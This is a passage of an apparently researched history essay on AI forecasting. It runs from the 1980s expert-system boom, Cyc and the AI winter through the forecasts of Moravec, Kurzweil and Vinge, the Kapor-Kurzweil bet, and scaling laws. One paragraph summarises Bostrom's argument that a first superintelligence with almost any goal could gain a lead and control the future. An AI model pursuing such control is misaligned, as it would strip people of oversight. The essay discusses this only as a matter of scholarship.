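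Other large firms followed. Time reported that IBM had 50 such systems running and that the chemical company Du Pont had 200 and expected 2,000 by 1990.

### The Fifth Generation and its rivals

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge and converse in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. American firms set up a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Britain responded with the Alvey programme, and Europe with ESPRIT.

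DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. According to Communications of the ACM, the programme assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. Some believers in scaling now say much the same about neural networks. In the 1980s the assumption was mostly wrong. Faster hardware could apply an expert system's rules more quickly, but people still had to write them. Speech recognition advanced, but DARPA gave up its self-driving land vehicle at the end of 1987. Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 with fast parallel computers for logic programs but no machine that could converse freely.

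Neither failure shows that experts had again promised human-level AI by a certain date. Muehlhauser concludes that the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow, profitable products. He knew of only three published forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, all based on trends in computing power rather than on expert systems. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened with the question of whether researchers were close to a breakthrough in "genuine intelligence", but was mostly about how hard even simple programs were. In 1984 the magazine reported that Minsky and Roger Schank, whose story programs Searle had criticised, thought expert systems used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

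Muehlhauser admits that where people searched may have biased his collection of forecasts, and people could have been ambitious without predicting dates. Japan's planners wanted much more than a program for checking orders. Still, his reading fits what companies were buying. The later collapse is therefore good evidence that investors can overrate a useful technology, but weaker evidence about forecasts of general AI.

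### Cyc's bet on common sense

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist who moved from Stanford to MCC, wanted machines to have general intelligence. He started from the problem that expert systems were brittle, meaning they failed badly on anything their designers had not foreseen. He liked the example of a skin-disease program that would diagnose a rusty car with measles. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper from his project, attributes such failures to the lack of rules as obvious as "Inanimate objects don't get diseases".

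Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, proposed to spend a decade entering this kind of knowledge by hand. They argued that people in an unfamiliar situation fall back on general knowledge and on analogies with things they already understand, so a program that knew more would learn more easily. For example, a program might have matched medicine with warfare, so that bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons. If it had a rule about sending infiltrators to weaken an army, but no medical counterpart, it could propose one and fill in most of the details itself, and a person would only have to check the result.

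Lenat expected the hand-entered knowledge to reach a "critical mass" by the mid-1990s, after which Cyc would learn mainly by reading. Lenat (1995) reported that the work had taken about 100 person-years and produced roughly a million axioms. He recalled starting with "little chance of success" but seeing no alternative. He was often more confident than that, and *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes an essay by Yuxi Liu on his repeated predictions of a breakthrough that never came.

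An abstract of the same essay, Liu's *Cyc*, puts the total after forty years at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, with no evidence of general intelligence. Communications of the ACM gives a much higher cost, more than $500 million from MCC alone, which is hard to reconcile with the century of labour Lenat reported in 1995. Lenat had originally estimated that the foundation would take about 2,000 person-years. Cyc eventually received roughly that much work, although over a much longer period, so its supporters cannot easily blame its failure on a lack of effort.

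Cyc did have some uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for the Cleveland Clinic that searched for patients suitable for clinical studies and showed the reasoning behind its choices. But developers had to add medical knowledge first, much as they would for an expert system.

*Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, concludes that Cyc mostly exposed the limits of symbolic AI. Part of Lenat's premise has held up better than his method. Language models are less brittle than expert systems largely because they have so much general knowledge, and they can often learn a new task from a few examples. But they acquired that knowledge from text, without the hand-built foundation he considered necessary.

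### Photocopiers, lasers and an eggplant

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in California, filmed pairs of people as they used a large photocopier for the first time. Working in pairs made them talk about what they were doing. They entered what they wanted to copy into an experimental help system, which assumed a plan for the job and displayed the instructions one step at a time. The system tracked their progress from a few signals, such as a closed cover or a pressed button.

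In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman shows how this went wrong. Sometimes the next instruction resembled an earlier one, and users wrongly concluded that they had made a mistake. At other times a wrong action produced the same signal as the correct one, so the instructions continued as if nothing had happened. A person standing beside the users would have heard their puzzled remarks and seen which page they were holding.

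Suchman concluded that plans do not control what people do the way a program controls a computer. Someone about to canoe down rapids may plan to keep left and pass between two rocks, but once in the water will respond to the current. The plan helps the canoeist get into a good position to use skills that the plan does not describe. A machine that makes a complete plan and then follows it would therefore not act as people do.

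Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied in *Situated Action* (1993) that a symbolic program can check its surroundings at every step and change its plan. Suchman's evidence does not rule out such a program. The copier she studied also had very poor information about its users, and a machine that could see and hear them would have avoided some of the trouble. She had good evidence against a common way of designing intelligent machines, but not against every way.

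The British sociologist Harry Collins studied tacit knowledge, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for knowledge that people have but do not write down. In the early 1970s Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. He found none that had succeeded using written descriptions alone. The successful ones had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, though contact did not guarantee success. Some builders had kept a certain wire short by copying a colleague's layout, without knowing that its length mattered.

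In *Artificial Experts* (1990), Collins applied this to AI, arguing that expert systems seem to contain expertise because their users supply what is missing. A calculator converts a height of five feet nine inches into 175.26 centimetres, and the user knows that nobody measures people to a tenth of a millimetre. Collins thought people learned such things by living in a society, so a machine would need to take part in one to match them.

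The laser study is strong evidence against building general AI from interviews and manuals, because experts cannot report what they have not noticed. It is weaker evidence against machines that learn from examples, because physicists could state the rule about the wire once they understood it, and a machine might detect a pattern like that before anyone put it into words. Collins's argument about society is harder to test, because text also records a lot of social life.

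Terry Winograd had written the program about coloured blocks that Lighthill admired. According to Communications of the ACM, he later said that its famous dialogue had been carefully scripted and that the program never worked reliably even with blocks. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean minister, argued that such methods could not produce real understanding of language.

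In one of Winograd and Flores's examples, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another person answers yes, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but absurd, because the person asking is obviously thirsty. Someone wondering whether damp had spoiled a roll of film in the refrigerator would mean something else by "water". Winograd and Flores concluded that no definition of the word could cover every such purpose.

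They also borrowed the philosopher Martin Heidegger's idea that a carpenter who is hammering does not usually think about the hammer until it slips or breaks, an event they called a breakdown. The designer of an expert system has to decide beforehand which objects and properties will matter. When something else turns out to matter, a person can reconsider the situation, but the program can use only the categories the designer gave it.

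Winograd and Flores argued mostly from philosophy and invented conversations, so their case has less evidence behind it than Suchman's or Collins's, but it explains well why programs with hand-written categories were brittle. Language models usually give a sensible answer when asked whether there is water in the refrigerator, which suggests that a machine can learn to respond to purposes without a complete definition. Winograd and Flores also held that speaking involves taking on commitments, as in making a promise, and that a computer cannot be answerable for a commitment, an objection that more accurate answers would not resolve.

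### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT later known for attaching dates to his predictions, made a different argument against central plans. Robots like Shakey built a model of their surroundings, used it to make a plan, and only then moved. They were slow, and their models went out of date when someone moved a chair.

Brooks built his robots in layers that connected sensors to motors. The lowest layer might steer the robot away from obstacles, the next make it wander, and a third send it towards distant places. All the layers ran at once, and a higher one could override those below. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, collected empty drink cans from people's offices without a central program or a central model of its surroundings. Its parts coordinated largely through what they could sense. When the wheels stopped in front of a can, the arm began to reach, and when something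 came between the fingers, the hand closed.

In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. He thought movement and perception had taken most of evolution's time, so reasoning and language should be fairly simple once a machine could move and perceive. Good had made a similar argument about lizards in 1962, and the success of language models counts against both arguments. Brooks's robots showed that useful behaviour in an untidy office does not require a detailed internal map, but not that insect-like skills would develop into human ones. David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, objected in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991) that people often act on things that are not in front of them, which sensors cannot detect.

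### The winter warning

The boom made some AI researchers nervous well before it ended. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel they held at a conference in 1984. Its chairman, Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who built R1), described a worst case for the next five years. The military's vehicles would fail, Japan would drop the Fifth Generation, every start-up would collapse and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the word AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". He thought it unlikely, but wanted the field to discipline itself and educate the public.

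Schank expected trouble from big companies, which were filling their AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. He feared that disappointed executives would complain to senior officials at the Defense Department. He also worried that product work was drawing people away from unsolved scientific problems. Ten years earlier a colleague had told him he was promising too much, and he now admitted his colleague had been right.

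John McDermott disagreed because he thought customers with mistaken expectations would simply become better informed, provided some systems proved useful. When someone in the audience asked for successful examples other than R1, he named several but did not know how much most of them were used or how much money they saved.

Much of the worst case came true, though not all at once. The market for computers built specially to run Lisp, the main AI programming language, collapsed in 1987. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026) explains that cheaper general-purpose machines had overtaken these computers. Other firms sold expert system "shells", which were inference engines without any rules, but acquiring the knowledge was the main expense, and customers wanted products that already contained it. None of the four best-known shell firms survives today.

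Many buyers found that a system meant to replace scarce experts required them to hire other experts to maintain it. DEC could afford that, but few other companies could. Even a good program might save little, since it often did only a small part of someone's job. As Senator points out, doctors spend much of their time on things other than diagnosis.

Expert systems survived in part. Oracle and other database companies built rule processing into their products, where it was no longer considered AI. Research continued too, but Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, recalls that researchers were still worried about an AI winter in 1993. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the cheap computers that had displaced expert systems later gave researchers in the rival field of neural networks enough power to train networks with many layers.

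## Forecasts from computing power, 1988 to 2014

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that machines lacked computing power, whereas the makers of expert systems had assumed that they mainly lacked knowledge. As a student at Stanford in the early 1970s, he had tried to make a computer judge distances from pairs of camera images, but the machine was far too slow to do it in real time. Moravec writes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his adviser, John McCarthy, believed existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI but that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

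Nobody can predict when a scientific breakthrough will come, but the price of computing had been falling steadily for decades. If computing power was the main obstacle, a forecaster could predict when machines would match human abilities using only an estimate of how much computing power a brain uses and a graph of prices.

### From the retina to a date

Moravec made this case in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and later revised the numbers. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from the retina, because engineers had already written programs that did part of its job:

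1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second, so it makes ten million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
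3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Matching the whole brain should take about 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

Moravec checked the result against Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible.

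The estimate also depends on what counts as matching the brain. Moravec's figure of about 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron assumed efficient programs that did the same job as large groups of neurons. Simulating the neurons themselves would take far more computing power. According to a 1985 magazine article quoted in a Physics Forums thread, also called *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, a Cray supercomputer would need at least several minutes to simulate a hundredth of a second of one retinal cell's activity.

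Moravec estimated a date by assuming that human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Suppose that $1,000 bought 1,000 MIPS in 2000. The price of computing power then had to fall by a factor of 100,000, which takes about 17 halvings. Computing power per dollar had doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every year in the late 1990s. Those three rates give 2034, 2025 and 2017, and Moravec settled on the 2020s.

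His forecasts changed a good deal over the years:

| Date of forecast | Operations per second needed | When they would be available |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | In about ten years, for a few billion dollars, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | In about 20 years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | By about 2020 or 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
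| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | In the 2020s or by about 2030, in a $1,000 computer |

Between the last two forecasts, the target rose tenfold and the budget fell tenfold, yet the predicted date hardly moved because prices were falling faster than he had expected. If prices keep halving every 18 months, even a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power shifts the date by only five years.

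The trend more or less continued. In 2022 Nvidia sold a graphics card for about $1,600 that could do roughly 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second. The card alone could not match human abilities, and Moravec had known that such hardware would also need the right programs.

Moravec expected the programs to arrive because programs in his own field had tended to improve as fast as their hardware. In the late 1980s, on machines of about 10 MIPS, programs for reading print relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Moravec expected learning to take over more of the programmer's work as machines got faster. This argument has held up better than his comparison with the retina. He also pictured very large computers at a factory processing the training data, then copying the results into huge numbers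 of cheaper machines, which is close to how companies now train and distribute language models.

### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's two dates

Working from the same trend, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived "before 2005 or after 2030". He used "Singularity" to mean the point beyond which existing ways of predicting the future would no longer work, because something more intelligent than people would be driving events.

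Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might arise in four ways. A computer might become superhuman, or a large network and its users might do so together. People might also connect themselves so closely to computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or use biology to improve their own brains. The first three routes depended largely on better hardware. He expected many false starts in developing the software, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become much more powerful than a brain.

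Unlike many forecasters, Vinge described what would happen if his forecast failed. At a workshop in 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons did far more computing than people generally believed, which could leave computers ten billion times less powerful than the brain. If they were right, Vinge thought, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of such complicated chips. The world would then have very powerful machines that never "woke up".

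Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s because of heat, but manufacturers kept increasing total computing power by building chips that did more operations at once. Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023 without a machine that surpassed people in all areas. His outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the idea famous, mainly through his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He argued that people misjudge the future because they assume the current pace of change will continue, when it keeps rising. In a passage reproduced in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), he wrote that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at today's rate instead of 100. The figure follows if the pace doubles every decade. If each decade is counted at the pace it reaches by its end, the first brings 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the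 tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. About half of the century's progress would come in its last ten years, so the claim depends heavily on the doubling never slowing down.

Kurzweil's dates come from similar calculations. He put the brain at up to 10 quadrillion calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020. He thought scientists would scan the brain in ever finer detail, work out its methods and copy them in software. Allowing time for this, he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. He chose 2045 for the Singularity because he calculated that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

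The hardware forecast for 2020 was much too optimistic. A good graphics card at that price did about 30 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations a second, less than 1/300 of the forecast speed. The forecast for 2029 looks far better, although brain scans contributed almost nothing to language models. Kurzweil still holds to both dates, according to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian article from itmania.hu in September 2026.

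Armstrong and colleagues asked volunteers to judge the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate. The researchers took this as a reason to doubt his later predictions. His success in predicting near-term gadgets is also weak evidence for his forecast for 2045, which rests on a more speculative argument.

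### The explosion, premise by premise

Vinge and Kurzweil both relied on some version of Good's argument that a machine cleverer than people could design one cleverer still. David Chalmers, who had criticised Penrose's argument about mathematicians, set it out so that an opponent could see exactly what there was to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

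1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, ban or loss of interest stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings. By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. He thought that software was the main bottleneck and that hardware trends were a poor guide. He said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years, but he gave it a better than even chance of arriving by 2100. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and still reject Kurzweil's dates.

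Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people should eventually be able to imitate it closely. He added that if evolution could produce intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to as well. Lucas, Penrose and Searle would object, but he avoided much of the dispute by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. If they use a method they can easily improve, such as a learning algorithm, a better version should follow. Copying a brain might not lead to a better version, since a more accurate copy would be no more intelligent.

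The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered this the argument's most crucial assumption. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain starts at 10% but halves with each generation, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started.

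Chalmers also saw that the thesis might fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because greater intelligence does not make a system a better designer. He replied that the thesis need only hold for one kind of system that people can build, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. That makes the thesis easier to believe, but it does not show that any such system exists. Chalmers later answered 26 commentaries in a reply also called *The Singularity*, and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on this thesis.

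The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers refused to define his three levels. The published paper does define them, but only by comparison, and the comparisons assume that intelligence is one quantity. To answer the objection that it is not, Chalmers restated the argument without that assumption. The restated version requires only some ability, perhaps programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same ability. Other abilities would grow only if they were linked to that one, so superhuman programming might bring better science without bringing wisdom.

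In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the writer and technologist Ramez Naam attacked the proportionality thesis with a simple model in which the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. A mind with twice the ability of its designers can do twice as much work, but that is only enough to design a mind about 1.4 times as intelligent as they are, or 70% as intelligent as itself, so successive minds become less intelligent. The model shows that greater intelligence does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. However, it assumes that each mind starts from nothing, whereas a real system could start with its own design and look for improvements.

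Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the problem a more general form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that a system's intelligence improves at a rate equal to the "optimization power" applied to it, meaning skilled effort, divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve. Early on, people supply the effort. After a point he called the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so the effort grows with the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence, intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance rises faster, growth slows.

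Bostrom thought recalcitrance, his term for how hard a system is to improve, might be low once AI neared human level. If one missing idea was holding AI back while computers kept improving, there might already be plenty of hardware to run it when someone found it. He argued that a takeoff from human level to superintelligence, if it came, would probably be explosive. But he gave no firm date for human-level AI, and he thought the experts surveyed at the time put too little weight on late dates.

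Much of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was about the consequences of an intelligence explosion. He argued that a system could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and that the first superintelligence might gain enough of a lead to control the future. These arguments gave people a reason to care about an explosion even if they thought it improbable, but they were not evidence that one would happen. Nobody in 2014 could measure recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, because no AI was yet doing a significant share of AI research.

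### The complexity brake

Many critics accepted that machines would eventually match human abilities but disputed how soon. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson allowed that superintelligent AI might exist in a century, but thought it less likely than Kurzweil's admirers did.

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves gave the most detailed reply to Kurzweil in *MIT Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that getting the software would require understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these would succeed by 2045.

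Kurzweil assumed that knowledge of the brain would grow exponentially, like computing power. Allen and Greaves's main reply was that science meets a "complexity brake". In a passage that Kling reproduces in *The Complexity Brake*, they explain that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. A computer has billions of identical transistors, but evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job, so each discovery tends to reveal more to explain. Duplicating a brain would not avoid the problem, because a wiring diagram does not show how the parts behave. AI programs built from scratch were at the time still brittle outside their narrow tasks.

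Kurzweil replied that the brain's design cannot be so complicated, because the genome that produces it holds a modest amount of information. Moravec had similarly argued in 1998 that because people have 100 billion neurons but only a few billion bits of genome, most of the brain must consist of regular structures that learning then refines. These arguments suggest that a fairly simple system could learn to be intelligent. They are less useful for understanding a finished brain, since a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to analyse.

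Allen and Greaves were right about neuroscience. By 2024 researchers had mapped the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but they remain far from explaining a human brain. Allen and Greaves underestimated the third route, however. The brake applies to explanation, and engineers trained neural networks to write, translate and program without first understanding how brains do these things, and without fully understanding the networks either.

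If AI research gets harder as it advances, that could slow an intelligence explosion. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The doublings had continued because companies kept adding researchers. An AI that could supply millions more might also sustain progress, but it would have to overcome the same rising difficulty.

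### Lanier on software and Geraci on religion

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, objected to basing forecasts on hardware. In a manifesto of 2000 he argued that software had not improved along with processors and, if anything, had become slower and more bloated as they got faster. Large programs remained brittle, and people still had to write and repair them. Even a computer a million times as fast would not fix a bad program. He also warned that people may make a machine seem intelligent by lowering their own standards, a worry that Weizenbaum's experience with ELIZA supports.

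Lanier described hand-written software well, but neural networks weakened his objection. The program that trains a network can be short, and most of what the network can do comes from running that program on a lot of data. Extra computing power therefore makes the system more capable. People still had to invent good designs and training methods, so hardware alone did not determine when machines would match human abilities.

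Lanier's argument is a stronger reason to expect the change to come later than to expect it to be gradual. A delay in software could lead to the surplus of hardware that Bostrom feared, so it does not necessarily make an intelligence explosion less likely.

In a 2008 article and his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared the forecasts with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. The ancient writers felt out of place in a corrupt world and expected God to replace it soon with a perfect one, in which the faithful would live in purified bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil, who treat the human body as a source of limits and death, expect an imminent transformation and promise that people will live on by copying their minds into machines. In their books, evolution and the growth of computing power guarantee the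 outcome, as God does in the ancient texts. Geraci suggested that such promises also help to win attention and money for research.

The comparison helps to explain why these books attracted devoted readers and why some of their authors might want to believe in early dates, but it does not show that the dates are wrong. Unlike an ancient prophecy, Moravec's figures can be checked against data such as transistor prices, and his hopes do not affect their accuracy. Geraci's parallel also fits the promise of immortality much better than the narrower prediction that machines will match people at work.

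### The bet between Kapor and Kurzweil

In 2002 Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to a charity the winner favours (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

Turing left many details open, so the two men wrote their own rules, published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). Three judges each interview four candidates by text message, one computer and three people, for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of conversation. The computer must then pass in two ways:

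- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

This test is much harder to pass than a short chat with a stranger. Even a computer indistinguishable from a person would fail the ranking in many trials by chance. Kurzweil has some protection against this because each session includes at least three trials, and he can call for tests before 2029 if he finds the money.

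Kapor argued that people understand the world through their bodies and emotions, and that much of what they know from experience never gets written down. He thought a judge with enough time would expose a machine that had only read about life. He could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on a school test or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which IBM's Watson did in 2011, but thought real imagination much less likely. Kurzweil answered that Kapor was judging several decades of progress by the current pace. He expected engineers to copy the brain's methods, and machines to gain experience through robotic or virtual bodies as well as by reading.

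The bet is still open. Kurzweil refused to count the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which some people said had passed a Turing test in 2014. According to Press and Appearances' *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of doubtful claims. Rao's *AI has passed the Turing test* (2026) and others have reported more recent passes, but these do not count either, because the experimenters did not use the bet's rules. In October 2025, the 525 participants in Barnett's question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), together gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

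Kurzweil is now the favourite, and the Finnish games that lasted up to 100 minutes suggest that two hours may not be long enough for Kapor to win. But if Kurzweil wins, he will probably do so with a machine that learned mostly from text and has no body. That would mean a system can learn more about human life from reading than Kapor thought, and that Kurzweil was wrong to think it had to copy the brain.

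### Always twenty years away

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied a collection of statements about AI going back to 1950 and found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these put it between 15 and 25 years after the forecaster was writing. They also tested a popular joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying, and found no support for it.

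A range of 15 to 25 years is suspiciously convenient, because it makes the subject seem urgent but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check the prediction. Armstrong and colleagues add that people learn to predict well when they get quick, clear feedback, which AI forecasters lack. Sarma and colleagues found the same weakness in 2026. Modern forecasts based on computing power centre on the 2030s, but too few AI forecasts have known outcomes to show how much to trust the modern ones.

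A forecast can fall in this cluster without being a guess. Moravec in 1998 and Kurzweil in 2005 both predicted dates roughly 25 years away, but they showed their calculations, and Kurzweil has kept to 2029 as it approached. Someone who was merely repeating "in twenty years" would by now be predicting the 2040s.

*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) found that about 70% of the forecasts in the collection came from the earliest AI scientists, from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or from people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Members of such groups read one another and share assumptions, so their forecasts are not fully independent. Vinge, for example, cited Moravec for both the hardware trend and the brain's computing power, so an error in Moravec's figures would have affected both men's dates.

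The 95 forecasts are therefore much weaker evidence than 95 independent opinions would be. This lack of independence weakens the case against AI forecasters in general, since most researchers of the 1970s and 1980s never published a date and are missing from the record. It equally weakens any confidence people drew from the agreement among futurists.

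## The case from scaling and trend lines, 2012 to 2026

In 2011 Allen and Greaves doubted that anyone could soon build human-level AI from scratch. In 2012 a neural network won a photo-recognition contest by a wide margin, and over the following decade similar networks learned to translate, play Go and write programs. They improved with more computing power and data. Maximalists could now argue by measuring what AI systems did and extending the trend, without relying on Moravec's comparison between computers and brains.

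### From ImageNet to GPT-3

The contest used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, many of them breeds of dog. Each program then had five guesses at the category of each new picture. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network with 60 million weights. Its five guesses were all wrong for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry.

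The Toronto network learned its own features, while the rival programs looked for features that people had designed, such as particular patterns of edges. Its basic design dated from the 1980s, but its makers had far more labelled pictures than earlier researchers, and they trained it in under a week on two cheap graphics chips. By 2015 the best networks mislabelled less than 4% of the pictures, while one trained person who took the test mislabelled about 5%. This was strong evidence that learning works better than hand-written rules for vision, but weak evidence about general intelligence, since these networks could only label pictures.

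Rich Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, drew a broader conclusion in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helps at first but later holds the programs back. He wrote that search and learning, the two methods that keep improving with more computing power, eventually overtake such programs, and he cited chess, Go, speech recognition and vision as examples. He called the lesson bitter because researchers had wanted their own insights to matter more.

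Sutton's history is a good reason to prefer learning to projects like Cyc, but it does not show that learning will reach human level. Learning systems also still needed some human insight. The Toronto network's design, for example, assumed that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture.

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, made general-purpose AI look more plausible. Until then, developers had usually trained a separate system for each task. GPT-3 could often do a new task after reading a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Nobody had trained it specifically to translate or add, but given several English words with their French translations and then another English word, it would supply the French. With 175 billion weights, it got nearly all two-digit additions right, about 80% of three-digit ones and fewer than 10% of five-digit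 ones.

### A law for prediction error

Shortly before GPT-3, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had measured how language models improve with size. Their measure was loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the text that actually comes next. If the model gives the next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of one half, the loss for that token is 0.69. At one tenth, it is 2.3. The researchers averaged this over a great deal of text and found that, with enough data and training, the loss followed a simple formula:

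**L = (N₀ / N)^0.076**

Here N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary, and N₀ is a constant of about 88 trillion. Ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a cut of about 16%:

| Parameters | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9% |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 19% |

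Loss falls steadily as models grow, but halving it takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. Kaplan's group found similar formulas for data and computing power. A company could therefore use small models to estimate how well a much larger one would predict text before paying to train it.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the advice that companies had drawn from this work. Kaplan's group had recommended that a developer with ten times the computing power make its model about 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's group found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, a model four times its size that had used about the same computing power but much less text.

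Loss still fell predictably, but the correction meant that developers would need much more text, and good text is limited. Hoffmann's formula also included a minimum loss that no model can get below, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. Kaplan's simpler formula cannot hold forever, because it would eventually put the loss close to zero.

Neither formula has a term for reasoning, planning or performance at any job. To argue that lower loss will lead to AGI, a maximalist has to assume that a network that predicts text well enough will acquire the abilities of the people who wrote it. Sutskever defended this idea in 2023 with the example of a detective novel, arguing that a model would have to follow the clues to predict the name that the detective reveals on the last page. But the name is one word in a long book, and a model can greatly reduce its average loss by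 learning grammar and common facts.

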